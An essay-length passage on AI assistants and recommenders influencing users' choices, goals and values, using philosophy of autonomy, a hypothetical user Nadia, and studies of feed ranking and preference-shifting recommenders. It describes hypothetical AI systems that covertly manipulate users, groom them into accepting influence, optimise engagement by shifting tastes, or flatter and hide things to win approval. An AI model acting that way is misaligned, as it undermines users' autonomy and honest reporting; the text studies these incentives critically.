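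The regress is a bigger problem for a theory of the self than for an assistant. A doctor doesn't trace the history of a patient's wish to be cured before accepting her consent, though he should hesitate if a relative seems to be pressuring her. An assistant could likewise take Nadia's considered answer at face value unless there are signs that it isn't her own.

But an assistant that influences her every day might be the source of that answer. A hypnotist could implant both a desire and the second-order desire that endorses it, and the hypnotised person would still pass Frankfurt's test. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Beth, whom manipulators secretly turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Frankfurt accepts that even someone manipulated this thoroughly is responsible for what she does, provided she endorses the desires that move her. Talbert agrees in substance,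 on the grounds that if Beth maliciously hurts somebody, the victim has reason to resent her ill will, wherever it came from.

Beth's manipulators wronged her, even if her present endorsement makes her answerable for her crimes. Her endorsement can't make what they did to her legitimate. So if authorisation decides whether an influence wrongs someone, it must come before the influence, or at least not result from it.

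### Looking at how a desire arose

The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 to look at a desire's history. Mele quotes Christman's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). The first is that the person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. The second is that her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

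Christman later changed the test. In the newer version, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it were she to reflect on it now, with an adequate account of how it arose. The review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that alienation means feeling constrained by a trait and decidedly wanting to reject it.

Both versions handle clumsy manipulation well. If Nadia learned that her assistant had been slipping stories about heart attacks into small talk on evenings when she was tired, she would probably be furious and want to be rid of the worry the stories had caused.

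A more skilful assistant might prepare her first. For two months it praises people who let experts shape them without asking questions, until Nadia thinks this is a sensible way to live. Then it starts bringing up heart attacks. When someone later tells her everything, she is grateful. She feels no alienation, so under the newer test her concern for her heart is her own. Under the 1991 test it might still not be, because in the first week, before the praise had worked, Nadia would have resisted it if she had noticed its purpose. Reaching that result requires tracing the process back to a time when her judgement was still independent.

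Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, explains why the newer test has this trouble, using the example of two people with exactly the same beliefs and values. One acquired them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Their present minds determine how they would respond to the story of their past, so he expects a test based on that response to have difficulty telling them apart.

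A defender can add that the imagined reflection must be free of distortion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that it is hard to say which influences distort a person's reasoning without already relying on the idea of self-government.

The review of Christman's book also raises an objection that matters more for software. Because the reflection is only imagined, a person could count as autonomous without ever having examined her life, and other people could judge on her behalf that she would have approved. An assistant that knows Nadia well might predict with 95% confidence that she would agree to some change, but it can also ask her. If it relied on the prediction, it would be substituting its own judgement for her permission, and at that confidence one user in twenty would have refused.

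### Learning which changes a user would welcome

Recommender systems raise the same problem on a large scale. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) share Ammann's worry about systems that make their users more predictable. They discuss several technical remedies, including one by the computer scientist Micah Carroll and colleagues that penalises a recommender for causing changes that would not have happened if it had shown people a random selection.

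Ashton and Franklin reply that some users like the way a recommender changes them. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A system that slowly gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, but doing the same to somebody who was content to dislike them might be manipulation. The two cases could look identical in a causal diagram, so the system has to learn about users' meta-preferences as well as causes.

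They distinguish several kinds of preferences that people have about their own preferences. A person can enjoy a film but wish she didn't, as with a guilty pleasure. She can also have a preference about what she will like in future, which may differ from what she wishes she liked now, since plenty of people are happy to keep their guilty pleasures. She may also care how a change happens. Someone who would love to learn about jazz from a friend might hate to find that an app had trained her to like it.

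They propose asking the person before the change. Film classification already does something similar by warning viewers about a film's contents, though not about its effects on them. A recommender could also show a user the preferences it has inferred. If those include a love of 1970s musicals, she could say that she watched them only because her mother was staying.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might get around their proposal by changing the meta-preferences first, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. They think meta-preferences are fairly stable. A nearby burger bar may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy. But a burger bar doesn't talk to you every day, so the example is weak evidence about how an assistant that does would affect your deeper wishes. Their proposal also requires the recommender to predict how each item would change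 each user, which is much harder than predicting a click.

### Four layers and five limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer a more elaborate model, in which a person's preferences form four layers. The first is short-term wants, such as Nadia's craving for noodles, and the second is instrumental goals, such as saving for a deposit. The third is identity, which covers longer-term commitments about what sort of person to be, and Kanwal and Tran place Frankfurt's higher-order preferences here. The fourth is abstract values, such as security or kindness. Reasoning isn't one of the layers, though the model tracks the person's beliefs separately.

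A system in the model tries to improve the person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, within five limits that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between layers, for example when longer hours at work, taken on to support a family, start to harm the family.
- Reflective endorsement limits how far the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently.
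- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may shift preferences.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate on average.
- Empowerment requires the system to favour keeping her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The limit on influence needs a baseline, which is an alternative way for the system to behave. Let θₜ stand for the person's preferences at time t, π for the system's actual behaviour and π₀ for the baseline. The gap at time t is the distance d between her expected preferences in the two cases:

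Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The system must keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period at or below a budget B, and each individual Δ(t) at or below a maximum δ.

Suppose the preference is how many pounds a healthy dinner is worth to Nadia. Under the baseline, an alphabetical menu, this value stays at £0. With the assistant's encouragement, it rises to £0.50 in the first month, then £1, £1.50 and £2. The monthly gaps from the baseline add up to 5. If B is 6 and δ is 2, the assistant is within both limits after four months. On the earlier figures, Nadia is now indifferent between the noodles and the curry.

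If the assistant then stops, and Nadia keeps her new concern for health at £2, the fifth month adds another 2 and takes the total to 7, so the assistant breaks its limit in a month when it does nothing. Any lasting change will eventually exceed a fixed limit on the total, even if the user asked for the change. Kanwal and Tran mean the second limit to control speed, but it restricts the size of the gap, so a jump from £0 to £2 in the first month would satisfy it. A cap on how much the gap may grow from one month to the next would control speed.

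The formula has no term for permission. The five limits are general rules, whereas a meta-preference, in Ashton and Franklin's sense, belongs to a particular user. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to set the numbers and the baseline, and they accept that the rules reflect moral choices and that other choices are possible. The model would fit the authorisation view better if Nadia could set B for each of her goals, with a high value for learning to like running and perhaps zero for her politics.

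The model measures reflective endorsement by the preferences the person has at the end, after the system has influenced them, so it doesn't supply the missing permission. The skilful assistant that made Nadia grateful for its manipulation would score well on this measure. Inner coherence has a similar gap, because a system could reduce the conflict between Nadia's noodles and her savings by getting her to stop caring about savings. Only the other limits, or her refusal, would prevent this.

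### "Make me someone who likes running"

Sometimes the user asks for the change herself. Katsafanas set out to enjoy running and succeeded, and someone could ask an assistant to help her do the same. The assistant would be influencing a final goal, but on the authorisation view this is among the easiest cases, because the person has named the change she wants.

Her request could still mean that she wants to run twice a week without dreading it, or that she wants running to become part of who she is. She has probably not agreed to feel ashamed on rest days, or to lose interest in the choir that meets on the same evening. Her request would not justify an assistant shaming her into running. The assistant should tell her about any likely side effects and what it plans to do, such as suggesting slow runs with a friend and asking afterwards what she enjoyed.

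### Nudges people set for themselves

People also arrange nudges for themselves, as dieters do when they put tempting food out of reach. Nadia could ask the assistant to hide the noodles until Thursday. On Tuesday the shorter menu would influence her as automatically as any cafeteria layout, but she would have chosen it. Kanwal and Tran mention economic models of temptation in which people have preferences over menus as well as dishes. In these models, a person can sensibly want fewer choices, because turning down noodles every evening takes effort.

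Self-nudging can make some deceptions acceptable. Nadia might tell an assistant, "If I've had noodles three days running, tell me they've sold out." The assistant's statement on the fourth day would be false, and a strict rule of honesty would forbid it. Yet she would seem to have little reason to complain, because she asked for the deception. Permission explains this case better than the tests of method do. The assistant should still tell her the truth if she seriously asks for it, since that amounts to cancelling the arrangement.

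Cancelling an instruction is harder to interpret when the instruction was meant to stop the person changing her mind. On Sunday Nadia tells the assistant not to show her noodles before Thursday, even if she begs, and on Tuesday she begs. Which request should count is part of the wider dispute about a person's earlier and later selves. For dinners, a ten-minute wait may be enough, because it gives a passing craving time to fade and still lets her have the noodles.

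### How much permission each level needs

An assistant can't ask permission every time it influences someone. A general request covers the ordinary means of carrying it out, but the assistant needs separate permission for influence that would surprise the person who made the request. If the curry kitchen has a new cook, the assistant should just tell Nadia, because anyone who asks for help with dinner expects such news.

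For actions, broad permission is usually enough. Nadia's instruction to "put the cheap dishes first" can stand for months, because she sees the list every afternoon and can change the instruction in a few seconds.

A person who lets an assistant influence one of their goals should specify the goal and the methods, and the assistant should ask again as the change proceeds. In March, Nadia may agree to let the assistant encourage her to care a bit more about her health. By June, health may matter so much to her that she agrees to anything that promotes it. Before asking whether she wants to continue, the assistant could show her what she said in March, so that she at least notices how much her priorities have changed.

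A person may also be able to withdraw permission for a change but not to undo it. Weimer retells Mele's story of Alice, an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin for her research. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but can't get rid of the craving. Mele concludes that she no longer has the desire autonomously, although she acquired it autonomously. Under his 1993 condition, a person autonomously keeps a desire only if she could get rid of it, or does not rationally judge it best to do so.

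That condition concerns Alice's control over herself, and it doesn't follow that someone who had helped her at the start would have wronged her. A tattooist doesn't wrong a customer who later regrets the tattoo, if the customer knew it was permanent. Similarly, an assistant may help with a change that is hard to reverse, but it has to warn the person first and get much clearer consent than it needs for help with a menu.

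Reasoning is the most awkward level for this view. Nadia can't fully judge a method of thinking before she has learned it, and she will then use it to decide whether to continue. If the lessons taught her to distrust her own judgement, she would keep renewing the assistant's permission. As a safeguard, she could take a break from the lessons, order her own dinners for a fortnight, and then decide whether to resume.

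At every level, the way an assistant asks for permission can make the answer unreliable. If a box saying "Yes, help me develop healthier tastes" were already ticked, a great many people might leave it that way, just as automatic enrolment raises membership of pension plans, but few of those permissions would mean much. No wording is perfectly neutral, and Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research on how questions shape the preferences people report. But a company can avoid the obvious tricks by leaving the box empty, making "no" as easy as "yes" and not asking again every week.

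Permission is also less reliable when a person has had little chance to want anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that oppression can taint people's reflective judgements as much as their everyday choices. The women in Andhra Pradesh who felt no anger about their dirty water might have told an assistant to leave the subject alone. A defender of this view would let the assistant tell them once how other villages live and then respect their answer.

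### What people accept in surveys

Surveys offer some evidence about which influences people would authorise. Most contrast automatic nudges, such as defaults and the order of a list, with reflective nudges, such as reminders and lessons. Researchers call these System 1 and System 2 nudges, after psychologists' names for fast and slow thinking.

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, surveyed 2,775 people in Canada and the United States to test whether they would find programmes aimed at conscious thought more acceptable than programmes aimed at subconscious processes. According to *Do Europeans like nudges?*, respondents generally approved of both kinds but supported those aimed at conscious thought more strongly. Hagman and colleagues found strong majorities in favour of a wide variety of nudges among 952 people in Sweden and the United States.

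In *American attitudes toward nudges*, Jung and Mellers surveyed two representative American samples. Respondents supported most nudges, but saw automatic ones as a greater threat to autonomy and reflective ones as better at improving decisions. Both samples opposed making people organ donors unless they opt out. People with a strong desire for control opposed automatic nudges in particular.

The preference for reflective nudges isn't firm. Sunstein (2016), in *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)*, reports a nationally representative American survey in which most people preferred them in important contexts, but many switched when asked to assume that the automatic nudge was significantly more effective. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers.

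People also care what a nudge is for. Another national survey, reported in Sunstein's *Which Nudges Do People Like?* (2016), found majority support for 22 nudges and majority disapproval of 12. Five of the unpopular ones were education campaigns or disclosure requirements, so giving people information to consider was evidently not enough to win their approval. Sunstein thinks respondents objected to some nudges because they considered the goals illicit.

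These answers concern mostly hypothetical policies for whole populations, and agreeing that a government may nudge the public is different from inviting an assistant to influence you. A majority also can't give permission for the minority. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, ran online experiments in three countries and found that most participants accepted gentle government interventions, while a substantial proportion opposed them and preferred plain information. A government has to choose one policy for both groups, but an assistant can ask each user what she prefers, and has good reason to because the surveys show that people differ so much.

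### What Nadia has agreed to

Nadia asked for a short list of dinners that would save her money and that she would enjoy. Her request authorises the assistant to list the dishes in an order that serves both goals and to tell her about the new cook. It doesn't authorise the assistant to hide the noodles or to influence how much she cares about her heart. The assistant may ask once whether she would like help with her health, and may offer the lesson in judging dinners by the month. If she declines either, the assistant may not pursue it for now, even if it has good reason to think she would be grateful later.

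If she says, "I wish I cared more about my heart," the assistant should find out what she means before acting. She might agree that, until the end of June, it will talk with her about food once a week and list cheap, healthy dishes first, without telling her frightening stories. The assistant should warn her that she may enjoy noodles less by then. The arrangement ends on that date unless she renews it.

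A person might tell an assistant after a long day, "Just decide what's good for me." The assistant can take that as permission to choose her dinner, but it is much too vague to be permission to change what she values. If she said it because the assistant had spent months praising her for not thinking too hard, it would not authorise even the choice of dinner.

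## Can influence be confined to one level?

To follow a rule that limits it to one level, an assistant must be able to influence that level without affecting the others. A menu meant only to save Nadia money may also give her a taste for lentils. If side effects like that are common, allowing an assistant to steer actions in practice also allows it to change goals.

### Menus that change tastes

Choice architecture, the arrangement of people's options, can affect what they want as well as what they pick. Moving burgers to a corner of a cafeteria for one lunch won't change how much anyone likes them, but a permanent layout probably will influence the tastes of customers who never eat anywhere else. People tend to grow fonder of what they see often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, and a default can lead someone to try a dish and find that she likes it.

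This creates a dilemma for people who defend steering only the means. They argue that because influence on choices is unavoidable, it should make people better off by their own standards. But if influence on preferences is also unavoidable, the same argument seems to justify shaping preferences for people's own good. Defenders who accept this become ends paternalists and lose their standard of success, because they can't judge a policy by the preferences it is changing. Those who reject it must explain why unavoidable influence justifies steering choices but not preferences, or give up the argument.

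They may not lose much by giving it up, since they can still defend a nudge on the grounds that it benefits Nadia. The harder problem is that even an alphabetical menu will shape her tastes if she reads it every day for years.

Their best reply is that people's deeper goals are hard to move. The philosopher Sarah Conly, who defends means paternalism, holds that these goals mostly stay the same however someone arranges the options. A conservative Christian is unlikely to change her mind about abortion just because a survey words the question differently. Sunstein also expects most nudges to have a modest effect on people's goals. If they are right, Nadia might come to like lentils after a year of curry, but her wish for a home of her own wouldn't change.

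A single menu can plausibly influence a person at only one level, but this is less plausible for everything that surrounds a person over a lifetime. Laws about work, marriage and schooling affect what people hope for, and political systems affect whether people support democracy. An assistant that someone asks about everything for ten years may influence them more as a school does than as a cafeteria menu does.

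Helping people act on their existing preferences can also reinforce those preferences. In a country where most people like unhealthy food but sometimes forget to buy it, a means paternalist would remind them, and the reminders would help sustain the national taste for it.

One possible solution borrows from John Rawls. Where people's preferences are easy to change, a government would promote goods that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as health and savings. Where preferences are firm, it would follow them, unless they were unfair to others or following them would undermine those basic goods. Citizens would settle conflicts between the goods by democratic debate. This is reasonable for a government but suits an assistant less well. Unless Nadia's love of noodles is firm, the rule gives no weight to her enjoyment and favours the curry because it is cheap and healthy.

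### Does choosing something make people like it?

Since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment, psychologists have studied how much a choice changes later preferences. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having picked something with drawbacks, which people relieve by liking it more. Another explanation is that people infer their tastes partly from what they have done.

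Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out in 2010 that the experiment could produce this result even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose Nadia's true liking is 7 out of 10 for ramen and 6 for pho, but her ratings can be a point too high or too low. On Monday she rates both at 7, then picks the ramen because she likes it more. If she rates them again, she will on average give the ramen 7 and the pho 6. Her choice revealed a difference that her first ratings had missed, but it seems as if the pho lost a point because she rejected it.

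Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated such an experiment 10,000 times with people whose preferences never changed. The simulated ratings still spread apart, mainly after hard choices, as dissonance theory predicts. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, though part of it can be recovered. Even without the proof, the simulation shows that ratings can spread apart when preferences haven't changed.

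Researchers have found two good ways around this problem. One is to have a control group rate the items twice before choosing. The choice can't have caused any change between those two ratings, so researchers can subtract that change from the one in the ordinary experiment. The other is to make the choice blind. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but the screen had shown only nonsense letters. They later gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had picked. When a computer did the choosing, their ratings didn't change.

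Studies with these better designs still found the effect, but it was smaller. Psychologists often report an effect as d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. An earlier review of free-choice experiments had found a d of 0.61, whereas Izuma and Murayama found 0.26 across four studies that dealt with the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found 0.40.

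Some choices seem not to change people's later preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, offered people lotteries for real money. In the first stage, one group saw eight target lotteries, each beside a plainly worse one, and so chose the targets. Another group saw the same targets beside plainly better lotteries and rejected them. Each target then appeared beside a new lottery, neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had chosen the targets before picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

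These results are compatible. The first choices between lotteries involved no sacrifice, so they gave people nothing to feel uneasy about, and people have less room to change their minds about a lottery with stated odds than about a holiday. But other evidence challenges the dissonance explanation. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* asked people to write essays against their own opinions. Their attitudes afterwards differed from those of people who wrote neutral essays, but whether they had felt free to refuse made no significant difference. Doing something may therefore affect people's attitudes more than having chosen to do it.

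The lab effect is also small, and it is unclear how long it lasts. One study followed people for three years and reported no significant difference from its control group at the end. Izuma and Murayama also doubt that this control group could rule out the flaw over such a long gap. Preferences also drift without outside influence. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people chose between some pairs of snacks twice in one session, and they were less likely to repeat their choice when more trials came in between.

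So picking the curry once, after hesitating over the noodles, might make Nadia like it slightly more. But a menu is more likely to change her tastes by leading her to eat the curry sixty times, and these experiments provide little evidence about that.

### A recommender that gains by changing people

A reordered menu might change Nadia's tastes by accident, but some software has an incentive to change them. A short-sighted recommender picks whatever should please the user now. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error to maximise total reward) may give up some engagement today for more later. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, so this kind of recommender can earn more reward by moving users towards the easier ones.

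In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to predict such preference shifts before a company releases a recommender. They represent a person's preferences as a list of numbers, and each item as another list. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's score, which represents the person's engagement with it. If Nadia's preferences are 3 for spice and 1 for comfort, a dish with 1 unit of spice and 2 of comfort scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The person picks one item from a selection, and the chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the selection multiplied by e^(β × score). A higher β means the person follows their tastes more consistently.

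The recommender's data include only the selections and the picks, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the hidden preferences from past picks and predict how they would change. To project what would happen with a recommender that nobody has used yet, the network can simulate a pick, add it to the person's history, and repeat.

The method also needs a way to tell which changes are harmless. Carroll and colleagues ask how the person's preferences would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random, and call the result a "natural" shift. They then score the items the person picks against three sets of preferences: those the person has at the time, those the person started with, and those the person would have developed under the random recommender. The total is high if the items satisfy all three.

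| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Trained for the long term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one (6.33 against 9.69), which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The order reverses when the systems are ranked by current engagement, so a company that tracked only engagement would choose the system that changed people most. The items people picked under that system were worth almost nothing to them, judged by the preferences they started with.

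The 40% figure needs careful interpretation because the penalised system was trained to maximise that total. Its higher score shows that training can reduce the shifts Carroll and colleagues measured, though with some loss of engagement, but it doesn't show that the total is the right measure of a good recommender. They describe their own list of safe shifts as cautious and incomplete.

All the people in this experiment were simulated too. Carroll and colleagues arranged tastes around a circle and made people more predictable in two regions of it, so a recommender would gain by moving them there. The long-term system gathered them in one spot. Sparr (2022) reports in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* that Evans and Kasirzadeh showed, also in simulation, that a simple learning system would polarise its users if seeing opposing views made them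 more extreme.

Such simulations show that software can find and use a way to change people if one exists, but not whether or how fast real people change that way, or whether any company's recommender has learned to exploit it. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. Their prediction method can also overrate a bad system. The long-term recommender's total was 6.33 when calculated from the true simulated preferences, but the trained network estimated it at 8.91. The network still ranked the penalised system higher.

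The model also can't distinguish a lasting change in a person's behaviour from a change in their goals, which matters for a rule about levels. Whatever produces the person's next pick counts as a preference, so the model would have the same representation for Nadia tapping the curry out of habit and Nadia coming to care about her health.

### Twenty years of book ratings

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of this incentive in a real business, using public ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. The study's measure, Barrier-to-Exit, estimates how much a reader has to do before their ratings show a change of taste. For a category such as thrillers, it works out each reader's usual range from their recent ratings. When a reader goes from above that range to below it, the measure adds up the scores in between, so a high barrier means that the reader rated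 a lot of thrillers during the change.

After Rystrøm allowed for how actively people rated books, the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over twenty years (1.018²⁰ ≈ 1.43). This is what one would expect if Amazon's recommendations had become better at keeping readers where they were.

The evidence linking the trend to recommendations is weak, though. Rystrøm had no access to what Amazon recommended, or to what people browsed and bought without rating it. The measure works only for people who rate many books and whose ratings then swing, which left about 50,000 readers out of some 15 million. The study also had no comparison group of similar readers who saw no recommendations, so a change in the books on sale or in reviewers' habits might explain the trend. Rystrøm accepts that the study is not conclusive.

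### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments on social media can test this better because researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. This looks like good evidence that a feed can change what people do without changing their opinions.

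*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that influence can be confined to one level. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who already used the ranked feed, turning it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the ranked feed on moved their priorities 4.7 percentage points towards issues that Republicans consider important and made them 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change.

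The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who had just switched to it were more likely to start following them. Following an account is an action, but it also changes what a person sees from then on. Even in chronological order, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Someone who turns the ranking off still follows the accounts it led them to, so an experiment that only turns it off may miss the effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes the same point about experiments that briefly hide like-minded posts from people whose networks the algorithm has already shaped.

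However, people had chosen their original feed themselves, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that those on the chronological feed may have been easier to influence in ways the survey didn't capture. If their explanation is right, the feed changed opinions by changing people's surroundings and didn't need to change anyone's deeper values.

Other researchers have rearranged feeds to change attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down X's feed for ten days, which narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings at once on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. One ranking moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up and insulting ones down. Across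 all five, the same gap narrowed by 1.5 points. It had been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

Stray and colleagues found an effect of only 0.027 standard deviations on their wider index of hostility. They found no significant change in empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences online. They suspect a platform-wide change would do more, since their software worked only on desktop computers and gave people who write posts no reason to write differently.

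Together these experiments show that the order of a feed can change people's attitudes, though the effects are small and depend on what the feed contains. They provide less evidence about goals. Dislike of a party and a low opinion of a president are not final goals, and a shift in policy priorities may reflect new beliefs about the country's problems. None of the experiments measured whether people had come to want different things for their own sake. Unlike a feed, an assistant can also argue with its user, and studies of persuasion by chatbots measure that influence more directly.

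### Evidence that would settle it

The company behind Nadia's assistant could test its menu on new customers who agree to take part. For three months, it would list cheap dishes first for a random half of them and list dishes alphabetically for the rest. Then everyone would get the alphabetical list. The nudge would have stayed at the action level if, after the switch, both halves ordered the same dishes and gave the same answers about how much they cared about saving, health and enjoying their food.

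If the first half kept ordering curry, the company would still have to find out why. They might have learned that the curry is good, which changes a belief. They might be tapping the same button out of habit, or they might now care more about cheap food. Giving both halves a free taste of the curry at the start would reduce the difference in what they knew, and redesigning the screen would disrupt the habit. The company would have to clear everyone's saved favourites before the final stage, because these could preserve the nudge's effect, as the followed accounts did on X. If people then chose cheap options in a different app too, the most likely explanation would be a change in their goals.

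A result of "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a small trial can miss a small effect. The company should say in advance how large a shift in goals would matter, and recruit enough people to detect it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic calculated that they needed 650 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so an effect of 0.03, about the size Stray and colleagues found, would take 650 × (0.2 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 29,000 people in the same kind of test. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers reduces the number, and a company with millions of users could run either version.

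Suppose the trial found that three months of cheap dishes made people care a little less about enjoying their food. The menu's makers could no longer call that effect unforeseen, so the menu would break the broader rule against influencing goals, though not the narrower one against targeting them. Nadia would also have good reason to want to know about the effect before agreeing to it.

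## When a goal changes, whose judgement counts: before or after?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an assistant should serve when those preferences change. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food.

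Alice may just be hungry, or she may have stopped caring about her health, possibly because of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues imagine that its makers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and that soothing her worries satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

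Nadia still wants to save money after the menu is reordered, so she can judge the change by that goal. But an assistant that changes someone's goals also changes the standard they will use to judge what it did. Thaler and Sunstein's test, that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", therefore gives two answers for Alice, one by her old goals and one by her new ones. Kanwal and Tran warn that serving a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Alice's earlier request for help and her request for fast food are both snapshots.

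### A model of changing preferences

Engineers often use a reward function to specify what a system should do. The function gives each action a score, and the system learns to get the highest total. Usually the function is fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it change with the person. Here θ stands for her state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates the system's actions. R_θ(a) is the score she gives action a in state θ. An action can change θ as well as the world around her.

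The same action can now have several scores, one for each state of mind she could be in. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single plan scores best under every state of mind she could reach. The designer then has to choose which states' scores to add up, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. One exposure turns him into a believer, and one step without exposure turns him back. In his original state, Bob scores an exposure at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a believer, he scores an exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. The table gives the totals for exposing him at every step and for always leaving him alone.

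| Plan and whose scores count | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose him, scored by Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Expose him, scored by Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Expose him, scored by Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Leave him alone, scored in any of these ways | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Leaving Bob alone always scores higher by his starting preferences, but exposing him scores higher by his final preferences, even over a single step, because the exposure makes him someone who approves of it. Scored moment by moment, exposure scores lower over one or two steps but higher over three, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone gives only 30.

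Even if Bob had objected more strongly, given how long he might spend as a believer, and scored the first exposure at −1,000, exposing him would still total higher over thirteen steps, with −1,000 + 12 × 100 = 200 against 130. He could lower his score again, and the believer could raise his own in response, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. Adding the scores up also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is hard to establish.

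Moment-by-moment scoring can even favour influencing someone who prefers to be left alone both before and after the influence. Suppose a woman scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. Leaving her alone for three steps scores 15, while influencing her for two steps and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gets a higher total because its influence raised her scores for both options.

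Existing training methods resemble some of these choices. Training a recommender for long-term engagement means adding up clicks as they occur, which is close to moment-by-moment scoring. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to using final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. They can then prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides something. Carroll and colleagues say these matches depend on several simplifying assumptions.

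### The reluctant poet

Judging by his starting preferences protected Bob, but this standard doesn't always prevent manipulation. A system that ignores someone's new preferences can still have an incentive to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. The best plan by his starting preferences is still to get him writing and keep him at it. Each further step then scores −10 by his new preferences, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because that is what he used to want. The assistant has changed his goals, but only as a side effect of the life he had wanted, and it gained nothing from the change itself.

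Relying on people's starting preferences can also trap them in those preferences. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stopped believing them, it would turn him back into a believer. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because a believer would ask to stay one. A therapy chatbot that had learned the preferences of a patient with unhealthy patterns of thought might likewise encourage those patterns, even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them.

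### Rules that try to leave preferences alone

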